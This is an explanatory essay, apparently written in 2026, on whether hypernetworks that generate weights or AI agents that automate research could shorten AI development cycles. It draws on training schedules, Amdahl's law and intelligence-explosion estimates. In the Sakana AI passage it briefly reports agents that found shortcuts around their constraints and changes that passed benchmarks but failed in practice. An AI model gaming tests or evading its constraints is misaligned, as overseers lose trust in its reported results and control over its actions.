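# Could AI systems that generate other AI systems speed up AI development?

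## How AI models are made and where the time goes

To make a new AI model, developers choose a layout for a neural network and then adjust the billions of numbers inside it, over weeks or months of computation, until the network predicts a very large dataset well. They then train it further to make it useful, test it and release it, usually after starting work on the next one. AI systems now do some of this work themselves. Some networks can output the numbers for another network directly, and language models can propose new layouts, write training code and run experiments. Either ability might shorten the time between generations of AI. If each new generation were also better at this work, that time might keep shrinking.

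Researchers disagree about how much AI systems that generate other AI systems could speed up development. Some expect generated networks to replace much of training. Others expect AI systems that do research to speed up development while training stays as it is. Sceptics doubt that anyone can skip either training or the experiments before it. How much time either method could save depends on where the time goes now.

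### Architecture, weights and training

A neural network takes numbers that represent a piece of text and passes them through a series of layers to produce a prediction. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own stored numbers, called weights or parameters, adds up the results and passes them on. The architecture is the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect. A simple layer that takes in 1,000 numbers and puts out 1,000 has a million weights. The weights start out random, so even a network with an excellent architecture produces meaningless output at first.

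Training finds better values for the model's parameters. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how predictions are scored using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The developer gives the model the first three words and checks the probability it gave to the fourth. The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 2.3 if the model gave "chocolate" a 10% chance, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and zero if it gave 100%. The average loss over a long text measures how badly the model predicts that text.

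Gradient descent is the method that brings the loss down. Calculus gives, for every weight at once, the slope of the loss, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. The algorithm then moves each weight a little way downhill:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step on batch after batch of text, covering trillions of tokens. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so extra chips can't run the steps in parallel. They can let each step process more text, which helps up to a point. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

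The Olmo models, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes with their training records, give a fairly clean example of what a change of architecture can do. For *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the developers changed the architecture of an earlier model, Olmo 3 7B, but kept the size (7.0 and 6.8 billion weights) and training settings similar. The new model reached the same loss on web text after 35% fewer tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after 49% fewer. This saved a lot of computation, but the developers still had to train the new model from random weights.

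### One development cycle

A development cycle runs from the first work on one generation of models to the arrival of the next. It begins with ideas, such as a different model architecture, a new mix of training text, or a change to the training method. Most ideas fail, and testing each one on a full-size model would cost too much, so developers try them on small models first.

Even a modest academic project can involve thousands of training runs. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose the mix of training text, trained roughly 7,000 trial models of 30 to 100 million weights. The smallest took 0.2 GPU-hours each (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour). The researchers then checked the results on models of 1 billion and 4 billion weights, which took about 233 and 1,700 GPU-hours per run. Including preliminary work and failed jobs, the project used about 51,000 GPU-hours, thirty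 times as many as a single run of one of its largest models.

Next comes the main training run, or pretraining. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a predictor on a very large corpus of data, and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence it produces. Pretraining also takes up much of a lab's schedule. *Olmo 3* (2025) is unusual in giving the dates. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of its 32-billion-weight reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Pretraining took about 47 of those days, including two shorter stages on selected data and on long documents. The 56 days exclude any time the team had already spent on ideas and trial models.

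Post-training turns the predictor into something people can use. Developers train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage where a model learns to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Raschka distinguishes the stages slightly differently, with pretraining supplying the knowledge and post-training giving the model access to it. Post-training took about nine days for Olmo 3, partly because the team ran each step several times to compare settings.

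Testing is the last stage, though in practice developers test throughout. They measure the model on benchmarks, look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and do more post-training if they dislike what they find.

Compute spending is divided differently from the time in Olmo 3's calendar. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the cost of the runs that produced their released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax respectively. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These estimates have wide error bars, and excluding the Hailuo video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%. Shares of spending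 can also differ from shares of time, because a lab can run a thousand small experiments in parallel during a week in which a single large run advances by only a few percent.

Most figures on how long the largest labs take to develop models come from outsiders. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025) put a frontier training run at about 3 months and the gap between frontier releases at 1 to 2 years. More recent figures are patchy. In a November 2026 forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) cited outside estimates of 3 to 4 months for the largest runs. gw also inferred a gap of 5 to 6 months between two OpenAI base models (models fresh from pretraining), one code-named Spud, from about March, and the other the base for GPT-6.2 Astra. This is guesswork from public hints. gw also says OpenAI was using two years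 of accumulated research and spare computing power, which would make the gap a poor guide to the normal pace.

Counts of models are easier to find, but they are hard to interpret. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published loss figures for 13 base models trained since GPT-3.5. That averages about one every four months since late 2022, but the count doesn't show which models were flagships or how far their training runs overlapped. *The Release Clock* (2026), a newsletter analysis, counted 8 flagship releases across seven labs in 2023, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. Such a count would rise even if the labs' development schedules stayed the same, provided each lab released more versions of the same base model.

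Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. From 3 months in early 2025, that trend would bring training runs to more than 5 months by the end of 2026. This is longer than the estimates gw cites, and public data are not enough to tell which is more accurate. Epoch AI expects the growth to stop at around 9 months, because a lab that starts a very long run commits itself to the methods and chips it has at the time, and a rival that waits for better ones can start later and still finish ahead.

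### Three meanings of "AI making AI"

In weight generation, one network, called a hypernetwork, produces the weights of another. In the most ambitious version, a hypernetwork would generate all the weights of a frontier model, eliminating the main training run. In a smaller version that already has practical uses, the hypernetwork generates only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a large model behaves while the model's own weights stay fixed. An adapter can replace part of post-training, but someone still has to train the large model it attaches to.

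A system that generates architectures produces only a layout, whose weights still have to be trained. In architecture search, a program proposes layouts, trains a small version of each, measures the results and uses them to propose better ones. This speeds up the ideas and experiments at the start of the development cycle. If the winning layout can learn as much from fewer tokens, as Olmo Hybrid did, the main training run also needs less compute.

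Automating the researchers is much broader, because language models take over the work that people do at every stage: thinking of changes, writing code, choosing experiments, reading the results, preparing data, designing the post-training and running the tests. Architecture design is only one of these tasks. Automating them doesn't by itself make the computation faster. An AI system that starts a three-month run has to wait three months, as a human would, unless it has found a way to shorten the run.

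### How much one faster step can save

Suppose that one step takes up a share f of the cycle and becomes k times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. Call the length of the old cycle 1. The other steps still take 1 − f and the faster step now takes f/k, so development as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. As k grows, f/k shrinks towards zero, so the total speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − f).

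A 3-month training run takes up a quarter of a 12-month cycle (f = 0.25). If weight generation made the run ten times faster, the cycle would last 9.3 months and development would be 1.29 times as fast. If it made the run instantaneous, the cycle would still last 9 months and development would be 1.33 times as fast. In a 6-month cycle, the same run takes up half the cycle, so removing it would double the pace.

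| Step that gets faster | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-month run in a 12-month cycle | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 3-month run in a 6-month cycle | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| The other 9 months of a 12-month cycle | 1.60 | 3.08 | 4.00 |

The bottom row shows roughly how much AI researchers could speed up development if they could speed up everything except the main run. The two approaches also depend on each other, because weight generation would help most once automated research had already succeeded. If AI researchers cut those nine months to one, the 3-month run would make up three quarters of a 4-month cycle, and eliminating it would speed up the cycle by a factor of 4 instead of 1.33.

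The steps overlap in practice, as Forethought notes, because researchers go on improving their methods while the next model trains. The rule treats the steps as sequential, so it overstates the time a lab would save by removing the training run, which would be less than three months. However, the small experiments are also largely training runs, thousands of them in the case of *LinMix*, so a way to generate the weights of trial models with little compute could shorten that stage as well. Developers run such trials to learn what training would do with a given layout or mix of data, and generated weights can show this only if they closely match the ones training would have produced.

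### One-off and compounding speed-ups

A speed-up can happen once, or it can compound with each generation of models. If every development cycle takes 12 months, five generations take 60 months. If a new tool cuts every cycle after the first to 9 months, they take 48. If instead each generation cuts the next cycle by a quarter, the cycles last 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 and 3.8 months, and five generations take under 37 months. The gap between the one-time and compounding speed-ups widens with every further generation.

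In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can.

A loop of this kind can also run down. If the first generation cuts the next cycle by 25%, the second by 12.5%, the third by about 6% and so on, the cycle levels off near 7 months and stays there. This is what happens when good ideas get harder to find faster than the AI researchers get better at finding them. Forecasters express the balance as a single number, r. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual estimate:

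r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Algorithmic efficiency here means how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of computing. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, which produces about r further doublings of efficiency. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates into what forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and the acceleration fades.

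Even if every generation of models brought a better hypernetwork for generating weights, the 12-month cycle in the example could never fall below 9 months, because the hypernetwork does not shorten the other steps. For speedups to keep compounding, every step that takes up much of the cycle has to get faster. The same applies to AI researchers, who cannot get the cycle below the 3-month training run by speeding up the other steps. They could shorten the run by using some of each efficiency gain to train an equally capable model in less time, which is how the loop keeps accelerating in Forethought's model of retraining.

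## The case for generating weights instead of training them

Wang, Wang and Wang (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that the weights of trained networks are a kind of data, like images or text. They point to more than a million public checkpoints, or saved sets of weights, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Just as an image generator learns what photographs have in common and can then produce new ones, a weight generator could learn what good weights have in common and produce a new network in seconds or minutes, without training it from random weights. They think developers still train every model from scratch more because of inertia than because of any shortage of hardware.

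Until recently, researchers mostly had to train a collection of similar networks themselves before a generator could learn from them. Damian Borth, a professor at the University of St. Gallen who has worked on the idea since 2020, said in TWIML AI Podcast's *Why Models Are AI's Next Training Dataset with Damian Borth* (2026) that someone who trains 1,000 networks in order to generate one more has gained very little. His group used other people's models instead. In *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025), Falk, Schürholt and colleagues trained a single generator on 2,000 image models from Hugging Face, which had many different layouts and 171 billion weights in total.

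### What a generator would have to learn

Wang and colleagues describe generation as drawing a sample from a probability distribution:

p(W | A, C, R)

This is the probability of a set of weights W, given A, C and R. W can be all the weights of a network or only an update to some of them. A is the architecture, including the size and position of every block of weights. C is what the network is for, which a user might give as a description of a task, a few example prompts or a dataset. R is the training recipe and the checkpoint's history, including how good the result was. Two networks with the same architecture and purpose can have very different weights if their developers trained them differently, so a generator that ignored R would treat good and bad ones alike. The user wouldn't have to supply R, because the generator could pick a suitable recipe.

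The paper divides the field into three regimes, of which adapters are the most mature. The large model and the shape of the adapter stay the same, so the position of every number is fixed and the generator only has to produce the values for a new task. Generators of mid-sized whole networks, mostly image models with 10 million to 200 million weights, are increasingly competitive with training. Architectures that the generator wasn't trained on remain an open problem, because it also has to determine which numbers belong in which layer. The mid-sized networks are still small by current standards. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model is 160 times the size of the largest.

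### Why good weights might be predictable

A network with a billion weights is a point in a billion-dimensional space, and almost every point in that space is a useless network. A generator can only work if the useful networks form some kind of pattern in that space. Wang and colleagues collect several findings about this pattern and are fairly careful not to overstate them.

Neurons, the units that make up a layer, have no natural order. Swapping two neurons, and making the matching swap in the next layer, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*). A layer of 1,000 neurons has more than 10^2567 possible orders, all equally good targets for a generator.

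The trained networks that a generator learns from can have the same neurons in different orders. Suppose a tiny network has two neurons, which multiply the input by 2 and by −3 and replace any negative result with zero. The output is 5 times the first neuron's result plus the second's, so an input of 1 gives 10. Another training run might find the same network with the neurons swapped. A generator that averaged the two lists of weights would produce two neurons that each multiply by −0.5, so an input of 1 would give 0. The generator therefore has to recognise reordered copies as the same network, or someone has to put the neurons in a matching order before training it.

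Low-loss paths also connect many good solutions. Gradually changing all the weights in a straight line from one trained network to another often raises the loss steeply, but researchers have found curved paths along which it stays low. Sometimes even the straight line works once they have lined up the neurons. Good networks are therefore not isolated points, but as Wang and colleagues note, this doesn't prove that all the networks that do well on new data belong to one region. Knowing a path also doesn't show researchers where to find a network with a particular property, and finding a path usually requires two trained networks to begin with.

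Training also seems to use far fewer directions than there are weights. Researchers have successfully trained networks while restricting weight changes to a small subspace, and have found that runs from different starting points explore much the same small region. If that holds generally, a generator has much less to learn. But researchers dispute whether a single dominant subspace exists, and the small details outside it may matter a lot. When Borth's group first compressed networks and reconstructed their weights, the reconstructed networks didn't work, even though the average error was very low. Borth compares such weights to the blurry pictures that early image generators produced.

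All of these findings are about trained networks. They are evidence that a generator could make more networks of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that it could make better ones.

### Borth's comparison: 350 GPU-hours against 12,000

On the podcast, Borth said that another team had reported using 12,000 GPU-hours to train TerraFM, a model that interprets satellite images. He said his group's generator, GeoSANE, could equal or beat such models with 350 GPU-hours. That is a 34-fold reduction, though Borth put it at 20 to 30, "depending on how you count".

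To build the generator in *GeoSANE*, Hanna, Falk and colleagues (2026) collected 103 models, mostly for satellite and aerial images, with about 38 billion weights in total, and cut the weights into 165 million short pieces. The generator, which has about 900 million weights, learned to compress and reconstruct these pieces. To make a new model, the researchers give the generator a "prompt", an existing network with the layout they want, already trained on ordinary photographs. The generator compresses the prompt's weights, draws random variations close to the compressed version and expands them into new weights. The team made ten candidates per prompt, kept the best three and fine-tuned them on each task for 50 passes through the data.

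On four standard tests, each model won two:

| Test (score out of 100) | TerraFM | GeoSANE |
|---|---|---|
| m-eurosat | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| m-bigearthnet | 73.1 | 74.2 |
| m-so2sat | 64.9 | 65.7 |
| m-brick-kiln | 99.0 | 98.6 |

Borth's claim about performance therefore holds up reasonably well, but the claim about computing is harder to check. *TerraFM* (2025) gives about 12,000 GPU-hours for a single training run on 64 GPUs. Hanna and colleagues don't give a total for GeoSANE, but they trained the generator on one Nvidia H100 chip, and 350 hours on one chip is about 15 days. The 350-hour figure probably covers the generator's training, but perhaps not an earlier stage in which it learned from general image models. Fine-tuning makes little difference to the comparison, because TerraFM needed it too.

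The 350 hours can't include the training of the 103 models that GeoSANE learned from. Judging by their names, several of these are flood-mapping versions of the Prithvi model, and *TerraFM* puts the training of the 300-million-weight Prithvi-2.0 at about 21,000 GPU-hours. Leaving this out is fair when estimating the computation needed for one more model, since other teams have already done that training, but it is misleading when judging whether generation could replace training altogether, because someone still has to train the models that the generator learns from.

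TerraFM is also a high baseline for training compute. *RAMEN* (2025) reports about 800 H100 hours for ordinary training of a satellite-image model, and *UniverSat* (2026) reports about 240, less than Borth's 350. These models may be less accurate than TerraFM, and the UniverSat project used about 30,000 GPU-hours including preliminary experiments. *FLORO* (2026) warns that GPU-hours on different generations of chips are not directly comparable as measures of computation.

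In GeoSANE's control experiments, the generated models scored about 11 points higher on average across ten datasets than networks that started from random weights and had the same fine-tuning. This average is rough because the datasets use different scoring scales. Fine-tuning the prompt itself, without generation, accounted for 7 of those points, and the generator added only the other 4. Those 4 points almost vanished when the team left the satellite models out of the generator's training, so the generator seems to have passed on something those models had learned.

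### What proponents concede

Borth hopes that generators will eventually replace pretraining entirely. For now, he says, the generated models are slightly damaged and need some fine-tuning. The method also needs a well-trained model as its prompt, because the quality of the result depends on the quality of the prompt. Borth accepts that this makes no sense within a single domain, since the user already has a good model. It was useful for GeoSANE because the prompt came from a different domain, ordinary photographs. A lab that wants a successor to its best language model has no better model to use as a prompt. Borth's group is working on a version that uses a summary of a dataset as the prompt instead of a model.

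Wang and colleagues concede that generated networks mostly match the results of well-tuned training but don't consistently beat them, and that generating a complete frontier-scale model is still an unsolved problem. They don't expect computing power alone to solve it, because distant layers of a large network depend on each other in ways that are hard to capture, and public checkpoints come from a mix of architectures and training methods. They also cite evidence that several generators mostly copied or blended the networks they were trained on.

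Wang and colleagues expect weight generation to prove useful first by replacing expensive operations that developers repeat many times, such as adapting a model to a new task or searching among possible models. They disagree with some critics who say it won't matter until it outperforms training for complete frontier models.

Critics ask for more than a faster development cycle requires. A generator that only matched the results of training, in a small fraction of the time, would still remove the main training run. But proponents start more modestly, with adapting existing models, which limits how much time they can promise to save. Post-training took only about nine days of Olmo 3's 56-day schedule, so faster adaptation would have saved little. A faster search among candidate models could save more.

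### From faster steps to a faster loop

Wang and colleagues look forward to a time when AI systems "routinely improve or create other AI systems", but they don't explain how the gains would compound. Their claims do suggest savings at several stages of development.

The earliest speedup is in experiments. A developer could propose 1,000 layouts, have a generator fill each one with weights, and rank them by their test scores within hours. Wang and colleagues describe a network that predicted all 24 million weights of an image classifier in one pass. The classifier then got 60% of answers right on a simple ten-category test. That is far below what training achieves, but a developer choosing between layouts only needs the better ones to score higher. However, the generator hasn't seen the new layouts before, and generating weights for unseen layouts is the least developed of the three regimes.

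The main training run could skip some steps if it started from good generated weights. Hanna and colleagues found that their generated networks reached high accuracy within the first few passes through the data. The saving might be smaller for a large language model than this suggests, because loss falls fastest at the beginning of training and generated weights would mainly replace those quick early gains.

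After the main training run, a generator could produce an adapter in seconds, replacing the fine-tuning developers do now. At the extreme, it would output all of a successor's weights, which would cut a 12-month development cycle to 9 months. If generated weights also replaced, say, four months of experiments, the cycle would fall to 5 months.

All of this could still be a one-off saving. For the gains to compound, each generator would have to help produce a better one. The most direct way would be to generate thousands of networks, test them, add the best to the collection and train the next generator on it. A generator might also supply the starting weights for its successor, or produce models good enough at AI research to design one.

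All of these routes need generated networks that contain something new, because a generator can't learn much from copies and blends of what its predecessor already knew. Testing adds information about which candidates work, and fine-tuning on fresh data adds more, but both make the loop depend on experiments and training again. A frontier successor is especially hard to generate because the developer would be asking for a quality R above anything in the collection, and probably for a larger architecture A as well. Wang and colleagues consider it an open question whether generators can systematically outperform training.

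Someone also has to train each new generator. GeoSANE's generator has 900 million weights, three times as many as the largest networks it produced. It processes networks piece by piece, so larger networks may not need a proportionally larger generator, and one generator can make many models. But if every improved generator took months to train, the development cycle would still include a long training run, for the generator instead of the model.

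## The case for AI systems that design and train their successors

Many researchers who think AI will speed up its own development expect language models to take over the work of human researchers, while gradient descent still produces the weights of each new model. Anthropic says in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that it already delegates a growing share of this work to AI systems. It argues that, with enough computing power, this trend leads to a system that can design and develop its own successor, though "we are not there yet". Li reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (2026) that Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.ai, calls this kind of recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to human-level general AI.

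### Why work through code

Most AI research consists of text and code, which current models handle best. A developer can write down an architecture in a few hundred lines of code, while a model's weights can be seven billion numbers that nobody can read. Language models have also learned from huge amounts of published code and research papers. A weight generator, by contrast, has to learn an unfamiliar kind of data from a much smaller and messier collection of checkpoints.

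Code also gives quick feedback. In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a roadmap for AI that builds its own successors. They see coding as the clearest route because tests can check a software change immediately, while results in robotics and medicine take longer and cost more, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). The tests still have to show that a change improved the system, which is harder than showing the code runs.

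The same agent can also work on every stage of the development cycle. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* describes ASI-Evolve, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that varies models, training methods and training data in a single loop. An earlier system, ASI-Arch, concentrated on architectures. Covering more stages matters because, by Amdahl's law, speeding up one stage can save no more than the time that stage takes. In a 12-month cycle with a 3-month training run, speeding up everything except the run can save far more time than eliminating it.

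Finally, a better model should also be a better researcher, so labs that improve their models for customers should get a better researcher as a by-product. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it reported results on an internal set of AI research tasks, such as debugging research systems, improving training recipes and helping to improve another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5, according to a Chinese survey of the field, Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026). OpenAI hasn't published the full tasks or how it combines the scores, so 57.9% isn't a simple pass rate, and it doesn't measure time saved. But the rise is what supporters of this view would predict.

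### Why ordinary training can stay

On this view, AI systems create a feedback loop by improving the research that produces their successors, whose weights can still come from ordinary training. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement doesn't require one AI to rewrite itself. A group of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers can improve recursively, as long as the improvements from one cycle increase the group's capacity to make more.

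Training also avoids a problem with weight generators, which have trouble surpassing the networks they learned from. A new model trained on data can outperform every earlier model, and a better training method written in code can train a network larger than any that exists. The argument doesn't depend on weight generation, though AI researchers could adopt it like any other tool if it became reliable.

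The obvious cost is that each generation still has to wait for a training run. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, answer that better methods can shorten the runs. Suppose that training becomes 30 times more efficient. A lab could use a factor of 3 to finish sooner and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 75% as long as the one before, the total for any number of runs is

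2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months

If each run is only 10% shorter than the last, the total is 20 months. The sum is idealised, since no lab can train a large model in a few seconds, but it shows how training could delay an acceleration without preventing it. Eth and Davidson also expect some progress from changes that don't need a long training run, such as better prompts, short fine-tuning and better software around the model. They concede that shortening the runs uses up efficiency gains that would otherwise go into better models, and that the gains may not be enough for both.

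### From Clune's proposal to self-editing agents

The computer scientist Jeff Clune set out an early version of this programme in a 2019 paper on what he called AI-generating algorithms. He observed that learned parts of AI systems tend to replace hand-designed ones. For example, researchers used to write rules for picking out edges and textures in photographs, until neural networks learned better ones from data. Clune proposed to automate the rest with algorithms that search for architectures and better learning methods, and that generate the environments in which AI systems learn. His precedent was biological evolution, a simple process that eventually produced human intelligence, though it required enormous resources.

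Language models made such a search much more efficient, because they can suggest sensible changes to a program instead of random ones. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, has built several systems on this idea, and in June 2026 it brought the work together in a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in Tokyo.

Sakana AI's LLM-squared project (2024), with Oxford and Cambridge, used a language model to find a better way of training language models from preferences. This kind of training uses pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. A formula called the loss function sets the penalty when the model doesn't favour the preferred answer strongly enough. The language model wrote a new loss function as code, and the system used it to train another model and measured how well that model answered questions. The system then gave the language model the score, and the language model wrote another formula.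 The search produced DiscoPOP, which blends two standard formulas. Sakana AI calls DiscoPOP state of the art, but the company's summary gives no figure for the gain. DiscoPOP improves only one part of post-training, and people designed the search that found it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), which Sakana AI built with the University of British Columbia, lets an agent edit its own code. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine (2003), a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

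Each agent consists of a language model and code that gives the model tools and instructions. The system picks an agent from an archive, has it modify its own code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. It adds versions that work to the archive, including some that score lower than the best, because a mediocre version may lead to a better one later. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that this lets promising changes develop along several paths.

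*Beyond superintelligence* reports that agents raised their score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 20% to 50% after giving themselves better editing tools and ways of reviewing their own work, among other changes. An agent that codes better may also make better edits to itself. But the language model inside kept the same weights, so the experiment didn't produce a new model. The rules for choosing and testing agents also stayed fixed. A successor called Hyperagents makes the part that proposes improvements editable too. According to the survey, the main difficulty is checking that such changes help in later cycles without shifting the system's goals or making it worse at something else.

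Sakana AI has also automated other parts of research with the AI Scientist, which generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. The company described it in *Nature* in March 2026. Sakana AI wants to run the AI Scientist on models designed for agents and have it build better models of that kind. It hopes to do this with modest computing power, because Japan can't match the largest American and Chinese clusters. The company has already run into problems, including changes that passed benchmarks but failed in practice, and agents that found shortcuts around their constraints.

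### Five levels of self-improvement

The September 2026 roadmap ranks AI systems by how much of the improvement process they control. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* explains that the roadmap is partly motivated by the hope that self-improvement could help with the rising cost of developing advanced models.

| Level | What the AI system does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed |
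| 2 | Finds its own weak spots and decides how to fix them |
| 3 | Decides what to learn next |
| 4 | Decides how to adapt after release |
| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process itself |

In a classification of 491 existing papers, 75.4% were at Levels 1 and 2, and only 5.9%, or about 29 papers, reached Level 5. Another Chinese article, Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026), puts most current work slightly higher, at Levels 2 and 3.

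Even the few papers at Level 5 don't necessarily describe systems that build their successors. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that researchers now use "recursive self-improvement" for loops that change an agent's prompts, tools or memory without changing the model itself. Under the roadmap, people may also set the goals, protect the tests and veto releases at Level 5. According to The Rundown AI, sustaining gains across successive generations of models remains an open problem.

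The levels measure control, not speed, so a Level 5 system could still be slow. OpenAI's safety framework measures speed more directly. One sign that AI research has reached the framework's highest risk threshold is that generational improvements keep arriving in a fifth of the time that equivalent work took in 2024.

At the leading labs, people still made many of the important decisions in 2026. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that AI wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's code for AI systems, but developers had to check it line by line and humans still decided which part of the code the AI should improve. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic described three possible futures and thought the most likely was one in which AI keeps speeding up software engineering while humans stay in charge of model research.

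### What happens after full automation

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research, from choosing the question to testing the finished system, and the stock of chips stayed the same from then on. They call such systems AI Systems for AI R&D Automation, or ASARA.

The research workforce would become much larger. In 2025 Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips needed to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected this number to reach many millions within a few years. The number rises because the computing power needed to run a model grows more slowly than the computing power needed to train it. With 100 times as much computing power for training, a lab would typically build a model that needs about 10 times as much to run, so the chips used to train it could run 10 times as many copies.

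Each copy might do less work than a human researcher, though. The first systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thinking, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to close much of this gap soon afterwards. They guess that the time for AI software to double in efficiency might fall from about six months to one or two.

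Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. Once they have written enough papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run twice as many researchers. In the table, each doubling takes either three times or one and a half times as many papers as the one before.

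| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, if they triple | Time | Papers needed, if they rise by half | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

If each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each takes only one and a half times as much, the doublings come faster and faster, and the simple model reaches infinite progress after eight months, though physical limits would stop it before then. The dividing line is exactly twice as much research, which corresponds to r = 1.

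The case for a compounding loop therefore depends on research ability growing faster than improvements become harder to find. The evidence for this is suggestive but weak. In image recognition between 2012 and 2022, the central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for post-training and new abilities, Eth and Davidson estimate that r is roughly 1 to 4 for AI software today. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and their successors in this scenario would not. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion under these conditions at 30% to 60%.

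Proponents also argue that AI software has plenty of room to improve. By one estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years, while the largest training runs in early 2025 used close to 10^26. If those figures are comparable, current training is about 100 times less efficient than human learning.

Progress could be fast for a while even if r is below 1. If AI software first doubled in one month and r were 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to a year's total progress from software and hardware at the time they wrote.

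A more direct test is whether an improved system is better at making the next improvement. AIDE², one of the closest attempts so far, uses one agent to rewrite the software around another agent that does research. In eight days without human help, it produced seven versions, each better than the last, and the gains carried over to tasks they hadn't seen before. But Huxiu's survey found no evidence that the improved versions were better at making further improvements.

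## The case that training and experiments cannot be skipped

Sceptics accept that some networks can produce weights for other networks and that language models can do a growing share of AI research. They doubt that either ability removes the slow parts of making a new model, which are working through the data and finding out which ideas succeed. They argue that weight generation faces problems of information and cost. Their main objection to automated research is that experiments need chips, however well they are planned.

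### Information has to come from the data

A language model can correctly name the winner of an election because its training text included news reports about it. During training the model predicted those reports badly, and gradient descent used the errors to change the weights. Sceptics can't see how a generator could produce the right changes without the text, the errors or the calculation that turns errors into changes.

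Part of this objection is a theorem. Suppose a generator with weights G receives instructions C and produces a network with weights W. If D is the data that the new network should reflect, then

I(W; D) ≤ I(G, C; D)

Here I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The new network can't hold more information about D than the generator and its instructions together held. If last month's election result appeared in neither, the generator can't put it into a network.

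However, the theorem doesn't rule out a generator that uses the information it has much faster than training would. Supporters compare this to protein folding. Predicting a protein's shape without simulating the forces between its atoms once seemed just as unrealistic, but AI systems such as AlphaFold now do it routinely. A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, and AlphaFold learned a shortcut from one to the other. A dataset, an architecture and a training recipe largely determine what a trained network can do, so a generator that read the dataset might learn a shortcut too.

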